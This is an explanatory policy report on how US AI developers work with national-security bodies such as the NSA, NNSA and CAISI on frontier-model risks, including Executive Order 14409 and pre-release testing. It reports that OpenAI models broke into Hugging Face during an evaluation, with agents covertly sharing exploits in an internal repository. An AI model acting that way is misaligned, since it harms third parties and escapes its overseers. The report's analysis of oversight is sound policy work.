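# How AI developers involve national-security bodies in governing high-risk AI systems

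## Why AI companies and security agencies need each other

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them and sell access to the public. Some of these models can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and some may be able to help with weapons or with reading encrypted messages. The companies therefore involve national-security bodies, which are government organisations that work on defence, intelligence, cyber security or weapons control, or that test technology for such risks.

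Three US bodies come up repeatedly. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, breaks codes and defends the government's most sensitive computer systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the nuclear arsenal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It is part of NIST, the standards institute, which now calls it CAISSI.

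### What makes a model a security risk

A model becomes a matter of national security when it gives people an ability that once required a state, or at least a team of rare specialists. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Software maintainers can use such findings to fix their systems, but a criminal with a similar model could use them to break in. More than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months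 to prepare, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

Weapons are harder to illustrate because the worrying details are secret. A student might ask a model how a reactor sustains a chain reaction as part of their coursework, while somebody else might start with the same question and move, over an hour, towards the design of a bomb. Anthropic points out in its account of its nuclear safeguards that the physics overlaps. A company without weapons expertise will therefore struggle to tell where the second conversation became dangerous. Chemical and biological weapons pose the same kind of problem.

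Encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a model that is good enough at mathematics may find a shortcut. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two attacks they had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but the NSA (2026) had by then told owners of national security systems to move to newer encryption faster, because adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope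 of reading it later.

Theft is another concern. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to build it and without the company's controls on its use. The Biden administration judged in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted the results of American AI work, and it listed hacking, insiders, investment schemes and research collaborations as methods competitors had used before. Discoveries can be worth stealing too. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' cryptographic work and build on it.

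A model can also cause harm without an adversary, by acting outside its assigned task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack without knowing its source.

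### What each side lacks

Anthropic describes nuclear weapons risk as hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone", and it made further progress only after NNSA staff had spent a year testing its Claude models in a secure environment. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it. NNSA still withheld its weapons secrets, and Anthropic withheld its users' data. Companies also lack information about adversaries. A company can see which accounts misuse its product, but not what a foreign intelligence service is planning or which of the company's employees that service has approached.

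Companies also have no legal power over outsiders. Anthropic or OpenAI can close a customer's account, but neither can seize a server or order a hospital to install a patch. Hugging Face faced the same limit as the victim of a breach. It could stop the intrusion and publish an account of it, but it did not know who was responsible and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

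Security agencies have legal powers and secret information, but they lack the AI models themselves. A frontier model runs on computers that the company controls, and an agency ordinarily gets access before release only if the company agrees. CAISI's testing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not cover every frontier company.

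Security agencies are also short of people with AI skills. In its memorandum, the Biden administration acknowledged that the change in AI had happened mostly outside government, and told agencies to use measures such as faster security clearances to make up a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent". Two years later the shortfall remained. IFP, a Washington think tank, judged the federal government "largely unprepared" for Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and estimated that properly resourcing CAISI would cost up to $84 million. That is less than the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software.

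Observers disagree about where the government's AI expertise is. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI, despite its small size, with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Both may be right, since the NSA has secret tools and tens of thousands of people at its Maryland headquarters, but it is a code-breaking agency, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many of its staff understand frontier models.

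How much companies and agencies depend on each other varies by risk. The government holds nearly all the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons, so a company working alone is guessing. When a model acts outside its task, the company probably knows more than any agency does, and it mostly needs the state to investigate and help it reach the victims. Cyberattacks and code-breaking fall somewhere in between, and both sides' knowledge is changing fastest in these areas.

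### From voluntary commitments to Mythos

The relationship began in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models internally and externally before release and to share information about risks; eight more joined that September, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies tasks on AI safety and security. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, survived, but was renamed in June 2025 without the word "safety".

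Mythos made security a top priority again. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that, ten days after the announcement, the chief of staff was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss a model that officials thought could transform national security. By the end of June, the administration had issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine certain models early, and had made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

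The Congressional Research Service sees this as an apparent shift in focus from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. The distinction is useful for reading policy documents but less useful in practice. The Hugging Face incident, for example, was both a failure of control over a model at OpenAI and a cyberattack on Hugging Face.

### The six roles of a security body

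Security bodies deal with AI companies in six roles, and much of the confusion about "government involvement" comes from using that phrase for all six.

| Role | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Tells the company things it cannot find out for itself | NNSA's list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons |
| Tester | Examines a model for dangerous abilities | CAISI's voluntary evaluations before release |
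| Adviser | Helps with a decision that remains the company's | US officials' consultations with Anthropic and OpenAI on what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses, and when |
| Recipient of reports | Learns of incidents and discoveries from the company | The two companies' reports of those weaknesses to the US government |
| Authority that can restrict | Delays, limits or stops the use of a model | The suspension of access to an Anthropic model in June 2026 |
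| Customer | Buys or uses the model for its own work | NNSA's work with Anthropic on running Claude in top secret settings |

One body often holds several of these roles, each with its own interests. For example, the government both receives companies' reports and seeks to restrict their work. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI of faster-than-expected progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration then asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. A company that expects a frank report to lead to a pause has a reason to report late or to look less hard for such results. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported promptly, but the next discovery might be reported late, perhaps by a company with less to gain from good relations with Washington. VandeHei likens the NSA's wider part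 in holding back unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", but approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking".

The NSA has its own conflict of interest, which predates AI. It describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Staff who defend systems want to repair weaknesses in encryption, while those who spy on foreign governments can exploit the same weaknesses, which are more useful to them if nobody else knows. The defenders' interest seems to have prevailed in December 2026, when the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, but outsiders would have no way of noticing a case in which the intelligence interest prevailed.

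Security agencies are also customers, which puts a different pressure on AI companies. On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the order on early examination of models, President Trump directed the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the same government wanted both to check the models and to use them. This relationship can go badly, as it did when the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after talks broke down over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a secondary account, the administration was at the same time working on a way for agencies to get around that designation and adopt Mythos. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial, praised the company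 for withholding the model and briefing the government. A company in this position cannot easily tell whether an official demand is about the danger of a model or the terms of a contract.

The Biden administration's memorandum tried to keep at least the tester and the customer apart. The AI Safety Institute was to test models for dangers to the public, while the agencies that might use a model were to judge whether it suited the government's own security work. There is a decent case against separating the roles too strictly, because experts with security clearances are scarce and a body that knows a model from using it may test it better. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that NNSA had worked with Anthropic for over a year on deploying Claude in top secret environments, and that their joint filter for nuclear conversations built on that work. The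 overlap seems to have done no harm, probably because no release decision depended on it. But Anthropic has since used the filter as a sales reference, listing it among past projects while setting out its hopes for a larger role for Claude in American research institutions.

A tester with no stake in the outcome is more credible, but someone must also be obliged to consider its findings. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline in June 2026. Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which it attributes to a contest among people with influence over the president.

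### Commercial accountability

An AI company must answer to governments, but it also has commercial accountability to its board, shareholders, auditors, customers, insurers and the courts. In September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. OpenAI had just announced a broad release of its Astra model, with the strongest cyber capabilities reserved at first for trusted testers. Investors will want to know how much that restriction costs in sales, and security agencies whether it is tight enough.

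The harder conflict is over information. Investors and auditors expect a company to disclose what matters to its business, but security agencies often need it to keep quiet. A director without a security clearance may have to vote on a delay that nobody in the room is allowed to explain. Customers and insurers can also lose evidence they could have used to check a company's claims. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, for example, raised reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. Bringing in the authorities does not settle what a company owes the people it has harmed. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record still expected the break-in to raise questions about liability and disclosure.

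## Which bodies to involve for which risk

No US agency has both the knowledge and the power to deal with every risk from a frontier model. The government's nuclear weapons experts work for the Energy Department, which has no general power to hold back an AI model. The Commerce Department, which does not design weapons, administers the export controls that took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026. A company therefore often needs one body to explain a danger and another to act on it.

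The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services defend theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the government's medical research agency.

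| Risk | Bodies with the knowledge | Bodies with the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | NSA; CAISI; CISA, on civilian networks | The NSA's director, who decides which models count as "covered"; CISA, over civilian federal agencies; the FBI and Justice Department, over attackers |
| Code-breaking | NSA; NIST, on public encryption standards | NSA, for national security systems; no single body for private ones |
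| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA; the Energy Department's national laboratories | Energy Department, over secret weapons information |
| Biological and chemical weapons | NIH; Homeland Security; national laboratories; CAISI | The FBI, once somebody plans an attack; no body with a specific power over the model |
| Theft of a model or a discovery | NSA's AI Security Center; FBI; the Director of National Intelligence, on foreign spies | FBI and Justice Department |
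| Access by foreign countries or nationals | BIS, with the intelligence agencies | BIS |
| A model acting outside its task | The developer; CAISI | FBI and Justice Department, if the model breaks into a system |

The table's entries on weapons draw on the membership of TRAINS, a task force of government experts who test AI for national-security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the task force began in November 2024 with the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and NIH. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. NIST does not say which member handles which weapon, so the table's assignments are partly inference. NIST also does not name NNSA, which the table includes because of its own work with Anthropic.

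### Bodies that are weaker than they look

CISA has legal powers that the other cyber bodies lack, since civilian federal agencies must follow its binding directives, but it is short of staff. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that budget cuts removed about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 employees, and that a 75-day shutdown of Homeland Security then put the remaining staff on furlough. The government planned to hire more than 300 people, which Frazier and Rozenshtein considered too few. In April 2026, CISA also did not yet have access to Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm, although the NSA and CAISI did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An agency that has not used a model will struggle to advise organizations such as water companies on what to expect from it.

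The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's 18 spy agencies. In October 2026 President Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The Force soon told AI companies to report incidents. The director's office had shrunk by then. One of Clayton's predecessors, Tulsi Gabbard, boasted of cutting its staff by 40%, and the next, Bill Pulte, sent several dozen career officers back to their home agencies in June 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company might go to this office for a warning about foreign spies or when agencies disagree with one another, but not to have a model tested.

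AI companies need help preventing theft as well as responding to it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service expects this could mean shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. In December the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the companies to counter them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA had already done similar work through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and The Washington Times (2024) expected the agency's partnership with AI firms to resemble its earlier work with security companies against foreign hackers.

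After a theft, the company needs the FBI, which can investigate and, with the Justice Department, bring a case. The FBI has said little in public about a special role in AI. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump mentioned the FBI and the Justice Department as able to deal with wrongdoing in an industry that would otherwise regulate itself. Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction doesn't cover a spy who copies a model by bribing an employee, although the theft is still a crime.

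BIS differs from other contacts because it can restrict a model without knowing much about how it works. BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said in June 2025 that the two would coordinate regularly. A developer that gives CAISI a frank account of its model should therefore assume that export-control officials can learn of it. The danger that they would use it to restrict the model is so far hypothetical, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June 2026 suspension.

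### CAISI's mandate and its two changes of name

CAISI's mandate dates from June 2025, when it was first renamed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that others had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its mandate also included work that has little to do with the safety of American models, such as assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign rules.

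The second name change mattered much less. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, but the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of 2025, and most people still use the older name.

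Under both names, the centre has been industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, but it has no mandate to approve or forbid models or to overrule other agencies.

The designation is still useful because a company can reach other experts through CAISI, where it would otherwise have to negotiate access with each agency in turn. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluators from across government may join the tests, some of which can be classified, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model can do.

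### Who decides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides decision-making among several government bodies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design the testing programme, and must consult the White House and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. The NSA's director alone decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting two White House officials, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department. The order does not require the director to consult the Commerce Department on that decision, although the department's CAISI is supposed to be the companies' main contact.

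The Congressional Research Service tried to name a lead agency for each task in the order. It put the NSA first for the classified benchmark and the Treasury first for the arrangement under which companies disclose their models. But it found that the agencies' proper roles in technical work, such as the benchmark, were unclear. It noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse.

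More of the control later moved to the White House. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that various officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency. The Super Intelligence Force followed in October, and its members included Clayton, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. By November, the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

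Even the NSA cannot count on getting the access it wants. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute over the model. A company talking to CAISI should therefore ask early who will decide whether its model is covered, who will choose the outside partners that get it first, and who could restrict it. The company may well get three different names, and should record them.

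### Is the NSA the only agency able to test top models?

VandeHei claims that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test top models, and says the same of "dealing with an unexpected encryption crisis", but these two abilities need separate treatment.

The claim is probably right about encryption, since code-breaking is the NSA's main job. But the companies also reported their discoveries to CAISI, which suggests they expected its staff to understand them.

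The claim is too strong when applied to model testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This figure comes from CAISI itself and doesn't show how deep each test went, but a centre that couldn't test top models would probably not have kept receiving them. The NSA is also not the leading expert on weapons. NNSA and the weapons laboratories are the right bodies to assess whether a model's advice would help somebody build a nuclear device.

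VandeHei's point about personnel is better supported. ABC News reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Some staff have left too. The 40 evaluations date from before the successor's resignation. CAISI has shown that it can test frontier models, but it might not be able to test several at once, or to keep testing if a few more people leave.

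### Four questions for choosing a body

Before approaching an agency, a company should ask what the agency knows about the risk, what it may lawfully do, whether it has the staff to do it now, and whether it also wants to use or buy the model. The last question is easy to overlook when an agency is eager to work with the company. An agency that wants the model may still be the best expert available, but the company should then seek a second opinion from an agency with no such interest.

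The answers also bear on who should lead the government's testing. In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about this, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). There was also support for giving the defence department a leading part.

CAISI is a civilian body that knows how to evaluate models and can borrow weapons expertise from other agencies. It has no operational use for a model that breaks into networks, so it has little to gain from the result of a test. But it lacks legal power and is short of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill for civilian-led oversight of frontier AI, argues that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". That is a good argument for a civilian agency that publishes its findings, but CAISI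 has stopped doing so. Critics of its informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its conclusions to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. It might, but if CAISI lost its independence in the process, the public would be worse off, and so would any company that wants its customers to believe the results.

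The NSA, an intelligence agency, knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge what a model would add. It also has the staff, the secret tools and, for cyber risks, the formal authority to decide. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said "it would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. But Himes was arguing for access, which the NSA could also have if a civilian body led.

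The main argument against the NSA as lead is that it wants to use the models it tests. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026. That month, according to Defense One, the New York Times reported that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and examining how well it found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The capabilities that make a model score highly on the NSA's danger test also make the NSA want it. When the agency's director decides that a model is covered, the decision also triggers the request for early access. Companies may refuse the access, but they cannot refuse the designation or see the test behind it, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

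**The defence ministry**, which in the US is the Pentagon, has money, people, wide authority over its own networks, and a direct interest in whether a model fails under attack. In May 2026, officials were discussing a plan for it to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). It is a reasonable choice for systems that soldiers will rely on, but the weakest of the three for models sold to the public, because it is a very large customer and its interest in fewer restrictions on military use can conflict with a developer's safeguards. Its dispute with Anthropic over those restrictions went to court, where a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

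The last two are not fully separate, since the NSA is part of the defence department. On balance, a civilian body is the best choice to lead on contact and general testing, with the NSA as the specialist on cyberattacks and encryption and NNSA on nuclear weapons. This arrangement depends on Congress giving CAISI enough money and stability to do the work; otherwise, the NSA will lead by default.

### Smaller developers

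Large companies can usually reach several agencies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on August 4, 2026 and agreed to the voluntary testing framework. A person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself. The government then declined to publish the framework and still had not done so in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Small developers therefore cannot read the rules their larger competitors agreed to.

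Smaller and open-source developers worry that these private talks will shape the market. Many of them release open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, and the White House has excluded such models from the testing programme. The exclusion spares them a review of up to 30 days. It also fits the administration's wish for American open-source AI to be used worldwide, which its top cyber official described in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and some do not know whether they could choose to submit a model.

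The complaint seems fair. Officials may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the name of an office to call. CAISI has a public page, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, but its examples of ways to get involved are federal jobs, guest research and collaboration with non-profits, which are not much use to a company that has just had an alarming test result.

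### An example: a model that writes working exploits

Suppose a developer with a few hundred employees finds that its unreleased model can write working exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The company has no agreement with the government and nobody with a security clearance. Before contacting anyone outside, it restricts access to the model and keeps the exploits off ordinary email.

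The company contacts CAISI first. CAISI can discuss the matter without a clearance, has no wish to use the exploits, and can check whether the result is as serious as it looks, since a model that defeats a small practice program may fail against well-defended software. The company describes the tests and the planned release date, and offers a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Because CAISI is short of staff, the company should also set a deadline. If a week passes without an answer, the company can write directly to the NSA's AI Security Center.

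The company should approach the NSA next, preferably through an introduction from CAISI, because the threshold is classified and only the NSA's director can say whether the model is covered. Before handing anything over, the company should get written terms that limit the NSA to testing and require a separate agreement for any use of the model in the agency's own operations. The executive order allows for conditions on use and disclosure. A company could reasonably go to the NSA first to save a step, and a large one with cleared staff could approach CAISI and the NSA at once. A smaller company gains more from having an independent assessment before it enters a process it cannot observe.

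If the exploits work on software that people use, the company should tell the software's maintainers at once, without waiting for CAISI or the NSA. It should also bring in CISA if the flaw affects government networks, hospitals or utilities. If the model has only attacked practice programs, CISA has nothing to fix yet.

The company should not contact military buyers at this stage, because a sales discussion would give it a reason to present the dangerous ability as a selling point when it needs a sober judgement of the risk. This includes Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations and may well be interested, since it is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor. The company has no reason to call the FBI unless somebody has stolen the model or the model has broken into a real system. NNSA has no role in this case. The company's lawyers should settle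 any questions about export rules before foreign staff or customers get access, and go to BIS if the answer is unclear.

The testing framework does not apply to open-weight releases, and the NSA may have no process for them. CAISI is still worth contacting because it has assessed at least one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. An outside test matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one because the developer cannot withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

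## Testing models before release

A developer with a worrying model has two ways to let the US government examine it before release. It can sign an agreement with CAISI, which may cover any national-security risk, or it can use the process in Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber capabilities and gives the main decision to the NSA. Both are voluntary, and a large company may use both for the same model.

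### How a CAISI agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. The parties have since renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson described the partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such a memorandum records what each side intends to do and usually imposes few legal duties. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of participating developers to at least five.

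The company first gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none. The public version will usually refuse to write an attack, and testers learn little from a refusal about what a criminal could get by bypassing the safeguards. But the version with fewer safeguards also makes the model look more dangerous than the product customers will use, so it makes sense for a company to ask for tests of both.

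CAISI's staff run the tests, and other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS task force. Testing in a classified environment suits questions that would themselves reveal a secret, such as a detailed question about a warhead. However, the company's staff may lack the clearance to read all of the findings.

In return, the company gets information about its model that it may use to improve the product. NIST calls these improvements "voluntary", and its announcement doesn't mention a pass mark or a requirement to wait for the results before release. A company that wants usable findings should therefore agree on a date for a written report while it can still delay the launch.

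CAISI can continue assessing a model after release, which is useful because users get around safeguards in ways that testers missed and companies keep changing their models. The centre counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's wording includes assessments after release, so CAISI has probably examined fewer than 40 models before the public could use them.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

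The order's third section gave officials 60 days from June 2, 2026 to set up the testing programme. Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber capabilities in a standard way, and for a threshold above which a model counts as covered. Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help make a pathogen but has weak cyber capabilities falls outside the order. Government experts would see that model early only if its developer had approached CAISI or another agency.

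Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn its own score. The clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The preceding sentence is about the threshold, so the phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model passes it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, which is also the safest assumption for a company.

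The voluntary framework described in clause (b) lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so a company may raise the question months before launch. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That wording makes the government the first trusted partner. A developer could presumably offer only a week of access.

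The order makes this access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Limits on use, for instance, would determine whether an agency that receives a model for testing may also use it against a foreign network, while insider-risk rules would deal with an official who copies the model for a rival. Under section 5 in the Federal Register text, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company's protection will depend on the agreement it signs, including what it provides if an official breaks it.

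Clause (b) also lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. Disagreements over the choice of partners seem likely, and the order has no rule for settling them. A company may want to favour its biggest customers, who would value a few weeks' head start, while officials may prefer a water utility that will never spend much on AI.

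Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only section 3, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. This is one reason critics still complain of de facto licensing.

### The 30 days in practice

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January 2027, the NSA's director finds that the model is covered, and the company cooperates fully.

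| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Training ends, and staff start using the model to write the company's own software |
| January 25 | CAISI begins testing a version without safeguards; the company asks the NSA whether the model is covered |
| February 8 | The NSA's director decides that it is |
| March 1 | The government's access under the executive order begins |
| March 31 | The first trusted partners, among them a bank and a power company, receive the model |
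| May 12 | The company releases the model to the public |

The 30 days end on March 31. Some press accounts, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, count them back from the public release instead. A company that planned on that basis would give the model to the government on April 12, twelve days after the bank and the power company got it.

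The gap at the start of the timeline is more serious. By March 1 the company's staff have been using the model for seven weeks, and they could continue indefinitely. If the company never plans to share the model with a trusted partner, the 30 days never begin because there is no date to count back from.

A model can do harm during that period. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May 2026, more than two months before the company disclosed it. AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review in the last month before release would have missed this unless a release happened to be close.

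A company can close the gap itself by treating the start of wide internal use as a release and asking CAISI or the NSA to examine the model beforehand. The objection is that developers produce far more versions of a model than a small testing centre could examine. A sensible compromise would be to involve the government only when a version is markedly better at hacking than its predecessor and is about to work with little supervision on the company's own systems.

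### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The government had been reviewing models without a framework. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. The framework was supposed to formalize such reviews.

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini, whose sources described the August 4 meeting with companies as a review of the "current draft", was less sure that the text was final. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official responded that the government would not "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified.

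The public therefore knows about the framework only through people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This differs somewhat from the executive order, which considers only cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. Officials may mean to apply both tests, but a company whose model is excellent at biology and ordinary at hacking cannot tell from the reports whether the framework covers that model. Several sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

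During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. Employees' access would also be limited, but Axios did not say whose employees. Nolan took the rule to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the company would lose some use of its best model for up to a month, and its engineers might struggle to fix faults that the testers found. But the rule could equally apply to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders. A company should settle which employees the rule covers before it agrees to a review.

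Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, and don't spend scarce time on versions the developer will discard. But testing this late leaves developers little time to fix problems. Retraining a model to remove an ability can take longer than adding a filter that only blocks it, and a company whose sales forecasts depend on a launch date will be tempted to use the filter. The CAISI agreements are better suited to early work because they allow for research as well as tests of finished models.

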